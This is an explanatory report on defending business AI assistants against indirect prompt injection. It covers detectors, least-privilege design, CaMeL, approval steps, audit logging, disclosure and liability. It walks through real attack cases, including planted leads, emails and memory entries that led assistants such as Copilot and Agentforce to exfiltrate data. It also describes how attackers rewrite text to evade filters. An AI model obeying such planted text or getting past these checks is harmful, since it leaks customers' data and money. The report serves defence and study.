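Retraining can work well against known attacks, as it did for the two small models on AgentDojo, although patient attackers could still beat those models. Wen and colleagues warn that models become more susceptible to injection as they get better at following instructions. Some of the newest models did best in the FrontierBreach results, which suggests that developers can overcome this tendency. But a company that rents a commercial model can't retrain it and has to rely on the vendor's work.

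Training is also difficult because the assistant's job requires it to follow some of the instructions it reads. A support ticket consists largely of requests, such as "please send the replacement to my office", and an assistant that ignored them all would be useless. It has to act on the requests a customer is entitled to make and refuse the rest. The shop's order records often show whether the customer is entitled to make a request, which is rarely clear from the ticket's wording.

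### Filters and detectors

The simplest filter is a second program that checks incoming text for signs of an injection. Determined attackers have defeated published filters of this kind, often by rewriting their text until it passes. Newer detectors therefore also examine how the model reacts to the text.

*AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that tests whether outside text caused the assistant's next action. Each time a tool returns a result, the software saves the assistant's state and replays the next step under four conditions, without running any real tools. Some replays use a cleaned copy of the result, with instructions removed. If the assistant tries to send an email after reading the original but not after reading the cleaned copy, the outside text probably caused the attempt. The software then puts the cleaned copy into the live conversation and lets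 the assistant continue.

On AgentDojo, no attack succeeded against AgentSentry with any of three models, while the best competing defence for each model let through between 1.54% and 7.26% of attacks. Assistants using AgentSentry still completed an average of 76.10% of their users' tasks while under attack. However, its replays add model runs to every step, and its detector wrongly flagged between 2.06% and 5.15% of harmless cases.

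False alarm rates that high are a serious problem because most of a company's work is harmless. Suppose an assistant handles 10,000 harmless tasks a day and 10 that contain an injection. At a false alarm rate of 3%, a detector that catches all 10 attacks also raises 300 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 31 is real. AgentSentry reduces the disruption by cleaning the text and continuing the task, but a detector that stops the task or calls staff would interrupt 300 harmless tasks a day.

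*Mitigating Indirect Prompt Injection via Instruction-Following Intent Analysis* (Kang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector called IntentGuard. The host program makes the model list the instructions it intends to follow before it answers, and ordinary software traces each instruction to the text it came from. If the source is untrusted, the program either asks the user or hides the passage and runs the model again. In tests on simulated web tasks, against attackers who knew how the defence worked, attack success fell from 100% to 8.5% on Qwen3-32B and from 72.6% to 10.9% on gpt-oss-20B, two models whose weights anyone can download. These are large improvements, but an attacker who can keep trying is still likely to succeed eventually.

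Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, looked inside the model instead. While a model reads text, it computes long lists of numbers called hidden states. The team trained a simple formula on those numbers to predict whether the latest tool result contained an injection. For a hidden state **h**, the formula is

*z* = **w** · **h** + *b*

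where the weights **w** and the constant *b* come from training, and a higher *z* means that an injection is more likely. Across eight models, the formula gave a randomly chosen poisoned result a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one at least 93% of the time, even for attacks and tasks it had not been trained on.

The models often followed the injections anyway. Dong and colleagues call this a "knowledge–action gap", and they used the score to narrow it. When the score is high, the host program starts the model's reasoning with a short reminder about injections. On difficult AgentDojo tasks, this cut attack success from 34.6% to zero on Qwen3.5-27B and from 47.2% to 2.9% on Qwen3-8B. The score also remained accurate when attackers rewrote their text to get past the model's defences, but that result covers only detection. Companies that rent a model can't read its hidden states, but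 they could use a small open model to score its conversations. The formula for Qwen3-8B worked about as well on conversations from other models.

Detection limits the damage only if it stops the action. When Capsule Security tested ShareLeak, Microsoft's safety system flagged the request as suspicious but did not stop the data from leaving, according to VentureBeat's *Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt injection. The data exfiltrated anyway* (2026). A separate control on outgoing data did not trigger because the assistant sent the email through an approved Outlook function.

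AgentSentry and IntentGuard also treat the user's messages as trusted. That makes sense when an employee uses an assistant to read email from strangers, but in a refund chat the user may be the attacker, and neither detector would check the user's messages for malicious instructions.

### Narrower logins and tools

Under the principle of least privilege, a program has only the permissions its job needs. Applying this to an assistant means reducing both the actions its tools offer and the actions its login permits. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) advises security teams to check whom an assistant is acting for and to keep its tasks within permitted bounds.

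The work starts with a list of the assistant's jobs. For the shop's lookup tool, a developer might proceed as follows:

1. Remove fields the job doesn't need. An assistant that answers questions about deliveries needs the order's status but not the customer's date of birth.
2. Separate reading from writing. The login behind the lookup tool loses its permission to edit orders.
3. Take the customer's number from the sign-in, so that the model can't supply a different one.
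4. Give jobs with different needs to different assistants, each with its own login. The assistant that reads tickets then can't run the sales manager's reports.

Restricting a tool may not be enough if the login it uses is left unrestricted. VentureBeat reports that Capsule found a coding assistant that had a rule limiting which files it could open but reached the same data by another route. If the login had lacked access to those files, every route would have failed.

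Narrow permissions make an assistant less flexible, and somebody has to update them as jobs change. Salesforce's *Best Practices for Building Secure Agentforce Service Agents* makes the customer responsible for this work, with administrators expected to design assistants that can reach only the information their tasks require. A small company may not have anyone who can do that.

### The Rule of Two

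Meta's rule is a quicker way to decide which assistants need the most attention. According to Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security*, an assistant should work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions, if it combines untrustworthy input, sensitive access and the power to change things or communicate externally in one session.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) uses an imaginary assistant called Email-Bot, which reads new messages from anyone, searches the user's existing inbox and sends replies. It has all three properties, so its developer has to give something up:

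- If it reads only messages from colleagues, strangers can't plant text, but it no longer helps with customers.
- If it can't search the inbox, it has less to leak, but it also can't check what the user promised last week. New messages may be private too, so this removes only part of the risk.
- If it writes drafts and never sends them, the user has to press the button every time.

The rule is easy to apply because nobody has to estimate a success rate, but it is crude. Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes an early diagram that labels the overlap of any two properties "Safe", including the combination Willison objected to: untrustworthy input and the power to change things. Evoke Security (2025) argues that the rule falls short, and quotes Meta's own caveat that it is not a "finish line".

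Counting properties also doesn't account for how strong each one is. A tool that can refund a purchase only to the card that paid for it counts the same as a tool that can pay anyone any amount. And because the rule applies to each session separately, it doesn't stop planted text from passing from one session to the next. Suppose one assistant copies a customer's message into the notes on an order, and another treats those notes as internal when it issues refunds. Each assistant counts as having only two of the properties, but together they carry the customer's text to the refund tool. To prevent this, the database would have to record that the note came from a customer, and the second assistant's host program would have to check that record.

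### Blocking the ways out

To prevent data theft, a company can block the channels through which data can leave. The host program can display answers as plain text, so the browser loads no images and the user has no links to click. It can also restrict web requests to a short list of sites. VentureBeat recommends that companies with assistants like the one in ShareLeak allow outgoing email only to their own domains.

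Limiting how much data an assistant can send helps when a channel has to stay open. Capsule's chief executive, Naor Paz, told VentureBeat that the researchers found no such limit in their PipeLeak tests and that the assistant "would just continue to leak all the CRM". With a limit of 20 records per session, the attacker could still have stolen data but would have needed 2,500 sessions to copy a database of 50,000 records.

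Defenders have to find every channel through which data can leave, and PipeLeak and SalesBleed each used one that Salesforce had missed. A list of approved sites works better than a list of forbidden ones because a new site is blocked until somebody adds it. The approved list still fails if a service on it passes requests on to sites that aren't on the list.

Blocked channels also do nothing about false refunds, deleted orders or altered bank details. For those, something has to check the action itself.

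### Checks in ordinary code

A check in ordinary code compares an action with records that the attacker can't write to. For refunds, a shop already has most of the records it needs. Its order system shows who bought an item, how much they paid and whether the shop has already refunded any of it. Its payment provider has a record of the card they used.

The simplest improvement is to take values away from the model. In the original design, the refund tool accepts an order number, an amount and a card. The rebuilt tool accepts only an order number and a reason from a fixed list. The payment system sends the money to the original card and works out the amount *A* for order *o* itself:

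*A* = paid(*o*) − refunded(*o*)

It then refuses the request unless the order belongs to the signed-in customer and *A* is greater than zero. An attacker who completely controls the model can choose which of that customer's orders to refund, but can't raise the price or redirect the money. A second request for the same order is refused because the first refund reduces *A* to zero.

Checks like these would have stopped both of Tenable's attacks on its travel assistant, the $0 trip and the leaked card details, and customers could still have changed their travel dates.

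These checks work best in the system that carries out the action, because they then apply to every program that uses it, including one run by a thief with the assistant's login. A company that can't modify that system can put the checks in front of it. VentureBeat notes that Copilot Studio lets a company connect an outside program that approves or blocks each tool call.

Code can only check what the company has recorded, though. The order system can confirm that a customer bought a lamp for $80, but not that it arrived in pieces. A company can reasonably tell a clerk to "be fair to customers with an unusual problem", but it can't write that instruction as a comparison between two fields.

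### CaMeL: fixing the plan before reading

CaMeL, a design published in 2025 by researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, uses ordinary code to check an assistant that does many different jobs. It addresses two forms of manipulation that Wen and colleagues distinguish, in which planted text changes either which tools run (the control flow) or the values those tools receive (the data flow).

Suppose an HR officer at the invented firm asks, "Send Anna the form she asked for in her last email."

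1. A planning model reads the officer's request and nothing else. It writes a short program to find Anna's last email, extract the name of the form, fetch that file and send it to Anna's address in the staff directory.
2. A second model reads the email and returns the name of the form. This model has no tools, and the planning model never sees the email.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It attaches a label to each value, recording where the value came from and who may see it.
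4. Before each tool runs, the interpreter compares the labels with rules that the company has written. One rule might say that a file may go only to people who have permission to read it.

If the email contains an instruction to send all 8,000 personnel files to an outsider, nothing happens, because the program has no such step. A subtler attack might make the second model return the salary spreadsheet's name instead of a form's. The program would then fetch the spreadsheet, but the interpreter would block it from being sent to Anna because it is labelled as readable only by HR.

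The revised version of *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) reports that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks with its security guarantees in force, compared with 84% for an undefended system. CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens on a typical task, and companies usually pay by the token. Somebody also has to write the rules and keep the permissions accurate. In the firm where everyone could open the salary spreadsheet, for example, the spreadsheet's label would have allowed Anna to receive it.

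The guarantee covers the assistant's actions but not the truth of what it tells its user. Kang and colleagues point out that such designs offer little protection when planted text puts false information or a phishing link into the summary of an email, because the assistant is still following its plan to summarise the email and show the result. CaMeL might therefore not have stopped the fake identity check that bunq's assistant showed a customer, since she had asked about her transactions and one of them contained the planted text.

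A fixed plan also works poorly when the right action depends on what the assistant reads. The planning model can't turn "Deal with this ticket" into a program without the ticket's contents. It could instead write separate branches for damaged goods and late deliveries, and the second model could sort the ticket into a category, but planted text could still cause it to choose the wrong one.

Wen and colleagues designed AgentSys to allow more flexibility. A separate worker model reads each tool result and passes back only values in a format agreed in advance, such as a date or a number. The main assistant never receives the original text, but it can use the values to choose its next step. This isolation alone reduced attack success on AgentDojo to 2.19%, and adding checks on the workers' own tool calls reduced it to 0.78%. Without an attack, AgentSys completed 64.36% of tasks, compared with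 63.54% for an undefended assistant. A number in the right format can still be wrong, so a refund's amount still needs to come from the order system.

CaMeL trusts the person who makes the request, which is appropriate for the HR officer. But if a dishonest customer makes the request, he also determines the plan, and only the rules on each action can stop him.

### Approval steps and the dispute over PipeLeak

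When neither the labels nor the order system can determine whether an action is proper, a company can ask a person to decide. In April 2026, Salesforce and Capsule Security disagreed about how much to rely on human review.

According to CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026), Salesforce accepted that PipeLeak's planted lead could mislead its assistant. But it called the emailing of CRM records to an outsider "configuration-specific" and pointed to an optional setting that requires human confirmation. On this view, a customer who let the assistant send email unattended had chosen the risk. Capsule objected that manual approval defeats the purpose of an autonomous assistant and that the fault was an insecure default.

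Capsule has the stronger case on default settings, because many customers never change them. *Salesforce Agentforce Agent Security Risks*, an assessment by the vendor Adversa AI, finds all three of Willison's conditions for data theft in Agentforce's documented default configuration. Salesforce soon conceded the point in practice by requiring confirmation for emails by default, according to Claw Times.

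Paz's other objection is weaker, because staff can approve emails without approving every operation. Suppose an assistant processes 500 leads a day, with three lookups and one email for each. Approving every operation would take 2,000 clicks, while approving only the emails would take 500. If ordinary code fills a standard reply from the lead's own record and sends it to the address in that record, those emails need no approval either, since they reveal only what the recipient typed into the form. Staff would then review only the messages that include other data, perhaps ten a day.

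Capsule also had a product to sell when it published PipeLeak. It launched publicly the same day, with $7 million in funding and a product that checks assistants' actions as they run, according to Help Net Security's *Capsule Security debuts with $7 million funding to secure AI agent behavior* (2026). The product uses small language models to judge each tool call before it happens. This saves people's time, but it relies on models to check other models. Elia Zaitsev of CrowdStrike, which sells a different kind of monitoring, told VentureBeat that analysing an assistant's intent "cannot always work".

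### What a reviewer needs to see

An approval step helps only if the reviewer can tell a bad action from a good one. The reviewer needs to see the exact action that will run, including every value, and the host program must take these details from the tool call. If the model writes the description instead, text planted by an attacker can make it describe a harmful action as safe. The reviewer also needs information from a source the attacker can't reach to check the action against.

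| Action awaiting approval | What the screen shows | What would reveal an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Email with customer records | The recipient and the full message | Often the screen itself, if the recipient is a stranger |
| New bank account for an employee | The old and new numbers | A call to the employee on a number already on file |
| Refund for a broken lamp | The customer's claim | The returned lamp, or a photograph that staff can trust |
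| Installing a software package | The package's name | An inspection of its code, which few reviewers have time for |

In the last three rows, a conscientious reviewer who looks only at the screen would probably approve the attack. The reviewer has a better chance in the first row, but an attacker can still hide data in a long web address or encode it so that it looks meaningless. The reviewer also never sees steps that aren't classed as actions needing approval. In EchoLeak and SalesBleed, the data leaked because the assistant's answer contained an image, and few people would think that displaying an answer needs approval.

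Knowing where a value came from can be as useful to a reviewer as knowing the value itself. If a reviewer is asked to approve a payment to account 4471 and sees that the number came from an email received today from outside the company, she has a reason to check it by phone. CaMeL's labels contain this information, and IntentGuard can ask the user before the model acts on an instruction traced to untrusted text.

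A worker who reviews 300 refund requests in a five-hour shift has one minute for each. If almost all of them are legitimate, she will probably start approving them by habit, so a company makes better use of her attention by sending her fewer, more unusual requests.

### A refund assistant, rebuilt

The invented shop's customer chat can combine most of these measures. In the original version, the assistant used a shared service account that could open every order. It could refund any order in any amount to any card and email any address, and under the Rule of Two it needed supervision.

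The shop rebuilds it as follows:

1. Customers sign in, and the order system returns only their own orders from the past 90 days, without card numbers or addresses.
2. The refund tool accepts an order number and a reason. The payment system works out the amount and pays the original card.
3. Refunds of up to $100 go through at once, but only one per customer per year without a return. Larger or repeated refunds wait until the warehouse has scanned the returned parcel.
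4. The assistant can send only standard emails, to the address on the account. The chat window shows no images or outside links.
5. A daily ceiling of $3,000 applies to all the refunds the assistant issues.

The assistant still has all three of Meta's properties. The shop chose to let it issue small refunds unsupervised because it can now say how much the worst ones would cost.

| What the attacker tries | Original assistant | Rebuilt assistant |
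|---|---|---|
| Getting another customer's address | Works if the model gives in | The order system refuses |
| Refunding a stranger's order to his own card | Works if the model gives in | The order system refuses, and the tool accepts no card |
| Claiming $500 for an $80 lamp | Works if the model gives in | The payment system pays $80 at most |
| Using a stolen customer password to get a refund | The thief gets the money | The money goes to the customer's card, but the thief can read her recent orders |
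| Claiming that an intact $80 lamp arrived broken | Works if the model gives in | Works once a year per customer |
| Getting the assistant to promise something the shop doesn't offer | Works if the model gives in | Still works |

The remaining refund fraud is much less attractive. To take $3,000 in a day at $80 each, fraudsters would need about 38 customer accounts, each of which had already paid for a lamp. The refunds would leave them with free lamps, which they would have to sell. A more resistant model would reduce these claims a little, but neither it nor a human clerk could spot a convincing lie. Resistance matters more for preventing false promises by the assistant, because no database can check every sentence it writes.

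These limits also make it harder to help honest customers. Someone who received the lamp as a gift has no order of her own to show. A customer whose card has expired may need the refund sent elsewhere. Another might accept $20 off to keep a scratched lamp, but the new tool doesn't allow for that. Couples who share a house can't ask about each other's parcels. The assistant also can no longer paste in a link to the courier's website.

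The original assistant could handle all of these cases, but now they go to staff. If they make up 8 of the shop's 40 honest refunds a day and each takes six minutes, staff spend 48 minutes a day on them. The shop could reduce that time with more code, for example by having the order system add a tracking link to a standard email. It can't do the same for the expired card, because paying a different card automatically would mean letting the person in the chat choose where the money goes, and a fraudster could then direct a refund to their own card.

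## After an attack: logs, repair, disclosure and liability

Even the rebuilt refund assistant will sometimes pay a dishonest customer, and many companies' assistants have far fewer limits. When an attack succeeds, the company has to notice it, work out what the assistant did, and undo what it can. It may also have to tell regulators and pay for the loss.

### Why a valid login hides an attack

Security staff usually look for things a legitimate user wouldn't do, such as signing in from an unfamiliar country. An assistant following injected instructions may do none of these things. In the pension-leaflet example, the HR system logs that a permitted login opened a file, and the mail system logs that one of the firm's own programs sent an email. Neither log records why the assistant opened the file, which is the only difference between the attack and normal work.

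Unusually high activity can reveal an attack. Microsoft's June 2026 guide to investigating Copilot treats more than 50 events per user in an hour as worth checking, according to TechInformed's *Microsoft playbook makes AI incident response a telemetry problem*. Heavy users and automated workflows can also exceed that threshold, while an attack that takes one contract will stay far below it. Copilot's records also flag suspected attacks, and the guide treats a suspected-jailbreak flag as a reason to investigate, not as proof. A planted email that gets past Microsoft's injection filter, as in ReLeak, probably leaves no flag.

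Logs also need to record more than the user's first request. *Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft Copilot* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a demonstration by Varonis on the consumer version of Copilot. One click on a link started an exchange between Copilot and the attacker's server, which based each new question on Copilot's previous answers. The exchange continued after the victim closed the chat. The opening prompt alone would not have shown what the attacker took. Microsoft has fixed the problem, which did not affect Microsoft 365 Copilot.

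### What a useful record holds

An investigator needs four things, shown here for the pension leaflet.

| Part of the record | In the example | What it helps establish |
|---|---|---|
| Content read | The leaflet's full text and its source | Where the instruction came from |
| Tool calls, with their values and results | Each employee number requested, and the email's recipient and contents | Whose data left the firm |
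| Person served | The employee who asked for the summary, and the login the assistant used | Whether the assistant exceeded her rights |
| Approval | Who approved the email, and what the screen showed | Whether the reviewer could have spotted the attack |

The record must include a copy of the content, because the original may change. Lyons (2026, *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds*) notes that after a Comment and Control attack, the attacker could rename the malicious code change "fix typo", close it and delete the assistant's comment. The copy must also be stored where the assistant's login can't edit it.

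Copilot's standard audit records meet part of this need. According to Microsoft, they include the user, the time, each file or email that Copilot accessed, its confidentiality label, and whether Copilot read or changed it. The records identify prompts and answers by number but leave out the text, which investigators have to retrieve with a separate tool.

Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* explains that Microsoft deliberately left the text of conversations out of the logs, for privacy and security. This is reasonable, because a complete log of the HR helper's work would be a second copy of the personnel files, open to whoever runs the logging system. Keeping the text separately, with tighter access, lets security staff see that something happened without reading everyone's conversations.

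Companies have to keep the logged text long enough for investigators to use it. According to Meta, the takeovers of Instagram accounts began 44 days before it discovered them, so a company that deleted its logs after 30 days would have lost the records of the first two weeks of a similar attack. Microsoft keeps audit logs for other companies' AI applications for 180 days, but customers have to turn on the logging and pay for it.

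Logs can also be wrong. In July 2025, Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio found that if he asked Copilot to summarise a file without linking to it, the audit log did not show the access. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You* says this could also happen by chance. According to heise online's *AI assistant*, Michael Bargury of Zenity had pointed out the fault at a conference in August 2024, a year before Microsoft fixed it.

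*Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (Knowles, 2026) reports that the platform failed to log four kinds of administrative change in late summer 2025. An attacker with editing rights could have removed an assistant's sign-in requirement, turned off its conversation log, published both changes and questioned it anonymously without leaving a record. Microsoft fixed the logging by October, but in November two of the four changes were again missing. In March 2026 Microsoft said its engineers could not reproduce the fault. Knowles works for Datadog, which sells monitoring software, but any customer can repeat her test by making a change and checking whether it appears in the log.

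### Repairing the damage

The company first has to find and remove the text the attacker planted, or the next request may set off the attack again. That text may be in a sales lead, an email or the assistant's own memory. In an attack called CoSnitch, Varonis researchers got Copilot to store an attacker's instructions permanently by having it summarise a web page. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reports that the instructions survived password changes and the cancellation of active sessions, two standard responses to a stolen account. Microsoft has patched the flaw.

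The next steps depend on the system that was attacked. A company can't recall leaked personal data, but it can replace any passwords or keys in the stolen files and warn the people affected. To identify those people, it needs a list of the files the assistant opened. If the log of the HR assistant's session lists 20 employees, the company can write to those 20. Without a log, it may have to assume that the attacker has all 8,000 files.

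A company can repair altered records if it knows what they contained before. In the earlier example of 200 false phone numbers and 300 genuine corrections, software can restore the old number wherever the false one is still in place, if the tool log holds the old and new value of each change. Where staff have since entered a third number, a person has to decide which number to keep. Without such a log, the company needs a backup from before the first false change, and it may not know when that change was made.

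Speed matters most with payments, because a shop can often cancel a card refund that its payment provider hasn't yet processed. After that, the shop depends on the recipient or the recipient's bank to return the money. A cryptocurrency payment normally can't be reversed. The daily ceiling on refunds therefore also limits how much money a shop has to try to recover.

A tampered release is the hardest to repair because the copies are on other people's machines. The publisher has to withdraw it, revoke the credentials the attacker used, publish a clean version and reach everyone who installed the bad one. Those users may also have to replace every password the software could read. Microsoft shut down more than 70 of its GitHub repositories after hackers planted credential-stealing software aimed at users of AI coding tools, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Hacked to Deliver Malware to Claude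 and Gemini Users*. Closing the repositories stopped further downloads but could not clean computers that already had the code. The article does not show that the hackers got in through prompt injection of an assistant.

### What vendors tell their customers

Vendors can fix an assistant that runs on their own servers without involving customers, and every customer gets the repair at once. After EchoLeak, Microsoft announced that nobody had exploited the flaw and that customers did not have to do anything, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. But a customer may still want to check its logs for signs of an attack, which it can do only if it hears about the flaw.

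Public notice of a software flaw is usually a CVE entry in the public register of such flaws. EchoLeak received one, but the flaw Korman reported, which left entries missing from logs, did not. Microsoft told him it had no plans to inform customers. It first said that flaws get a CVE entry when customers have to take action, then that it had rated this one "important" and not "critical". Korman accepts that the second reason follows Microsoft's policy but thinks the company should judge each vulnerability individually. He also argues that Microsoft should have told customers, because companies use audit logs in lawsuits and to meet legal requirements. His argument is the better one, because the repair corrected only future logs and customers went on relying on old ones that might be incomplete.

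An entry may also contain little information. When Cato published ReLeak in December 2026, two of its three entries were still marked "reserved", with a number but no description, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft had patched both flaws in November.

A vendor's failure to disclose a flaw does more harm when customers install or configure the software themselves. SecurityWeek reports that Aonan Guan and his colleagues received $100 from Anthropic, $1,337 from Google and $500 from GitHub for the Comment and Control findings. Anthropic paid in November 2025 and GitHub in March 2026. By mid-April, none of the three had published an advisory or a CVE entry, according to Lyons.

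Guan knew that some users had pinned a vulnerable version, meaning their workflows name that exact release and never update automatically. Pinning is a common precaution against tampered releases, so a careful project may keep the old flaw. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* points out that vulnerability scanners will not report this flaw without a CVE entry.

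Updating may not be enough. Guan told SecurityWeek that Google's fix added warnings to the system prompt but did not change the assistant's tools. A project on any version therefore has to check who can trigger the assistant, which tools it has and which secrets it can reach. Anthropic's documentation advises using its review tool only on trusted code changes and requiring a maintainer's approval before workflows run for outside contributors.

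None of the three companies answered Lyons's questions, but their approach can be defended. Anthropic did put a warning in its public documentation. An ordinary advisory names a faulty version and a repaired one, but nobody has a version that is immune to prompt injection. An advisory about what GitHub called an architectural limitation might stay open indefinitely. Publicity can also help attackers before users have changed their settings.

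For these reasons an advisory would have been awkward to write, but that doesn't explain why users got none. It could have listed the affected products and told users to withhold secrets until they had checked their workflows. Few people reread the documentation of a tool they have already installed. Practice has varied since then, and later flaws in Anthropic's Claude Code did get an entry in the register.

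Vendors also attribute some weaknesses to customer configuration, as Salesforce did with PipeLeak. This can be accurate, but it leaves the customer to find the unsafe setting and may affect who pays for the damage.

### Personal data and the 72-hour rule

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to protect personal data with security appropriate to the risk. Its definition of a personal data breach includes unauthorised disclosure of, or access to, personal data, as well as unlawful alteration or loss. An assistant causes a breach if it emails a personnel file to a stranger or replaces an employee's bank details with a fraudster's. It may also be a breach if a colleague sees a confidential file because of careless sharing settings.

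The organisation responsible for the data must notify its regulator without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach. It needn't do so if the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected. The notice should include the approximate number of people and records affected where possible, but the organisation will find this hard to estimate if its logs don't show what the assistant read. The law allows it to report what it knows and send further details as it investigates.

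A vendor that processes data on a customer's behalf has to tell the customer about a breach without undue delay. A flaw that researchers have demonstrated but nobody has used on real data is not itself a breach, so the notification rules don't require the vendor to announce it. Microsoft could therefore spend months patching ReLeak before customers heard of it without necessarily breaking those rules, provided nobody had exploited it.

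### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A company can also be liable for what its assistant tells customers. The best-known case involved no attack. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Air Canada's website chatbot told Moffatt that travellers could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for the reduction, which the airline refused.

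In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which it called "a remarkable submission". It held the airline "responsible for all the information on its website", whether on a fixed page or in a chat. It also saw no reason customers should have to check one part of the site against another.

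The legal ground was negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was misleading and made negligently, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result.

The *Moffatt* decision carries limited weight. Business Law Today notes that it doesn't come from a court, and Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, calls it low-level and "only rather superficially analyzed". Barry Sookman, a Canadian lawyer, describes it in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. Air Canada didn't produce the contract terms it relied on, so the tribunal didn't decide whether suitable terms could have protected it. The airline also didn't explain what kind of chatbot it used, so the case may not have involved a language model.

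When someone has manipulated the assistant, the result of the same legal test depends on who did it. A customer who tricks the shop's assistant into promising a free lamp will struggle to show that he reasonably relied on the promise. A customer has a much better claim if she receives false advice because a stranger planted text, as in the bunq demonstration, since she had no reason to doubt her bank's app. Her case would probably depend on whether the bank had taken reasonable care, and Moffatt gives little guidance on how much protection against injection reasonable care requires.

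### Who pays for a false refund or payment

When a shop's AI assistant issues a fraudulent refund, the shop loses its own money. It can try to recover the money from the customer, if it can find them, or from the assistant's vendor, if its contract with the vendor allows. The vendor will have a stronger defence if the shop switched off an approval step than if the product came without one. An employer that sends a salary to a fraudster's account normally still owes the employee her wages.

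Liability for payments made by a shopper's own assistant is less settled. Hogan Lovells' *Agentic payments and the new fraud landscape for retailers* explains that payment providers must reimburse consumers for payments they did not authorise. A consumer has clearly not authorised a payment made by a thief who stole the assistant's credentials. If a web page tricks the assistant into buying the wrong thing, however, the payment comes from the right account with valid credentials, even though the consumer never wanted it. The law firm thinks providers may have to refund such payments, particularly if they have no evidence that the consumer agreed. It also warns that dishonest customers could blame their assistants for purchases they wanted, and suggests that legislation may have to divide the losses more fairly.

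American consumers may have to bear the loss when an AI assistant makes a wrong purchase. Aaron Painter, whose company Nametag sells identity checks, told Kiplinger that banks regard customers who authorise an assistant to act as responsible for what it buys. This is his view of bank practice, and the law may differ. Kiplinger names American Express as the only card provider with protection against incorrect purchases by AI.

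The disagreement is about whether permission to shop counts as permission for each purchase. A confirmation that shows the seller and the price would settle many disputes, but it would make shopping somewhat less convenient. Companies also have less protection, because consumer protections often don't apply in full to business accounts. For consumers, Painter recommends a separate account with a limited balance, which caps the loss no matter who has to bear it.
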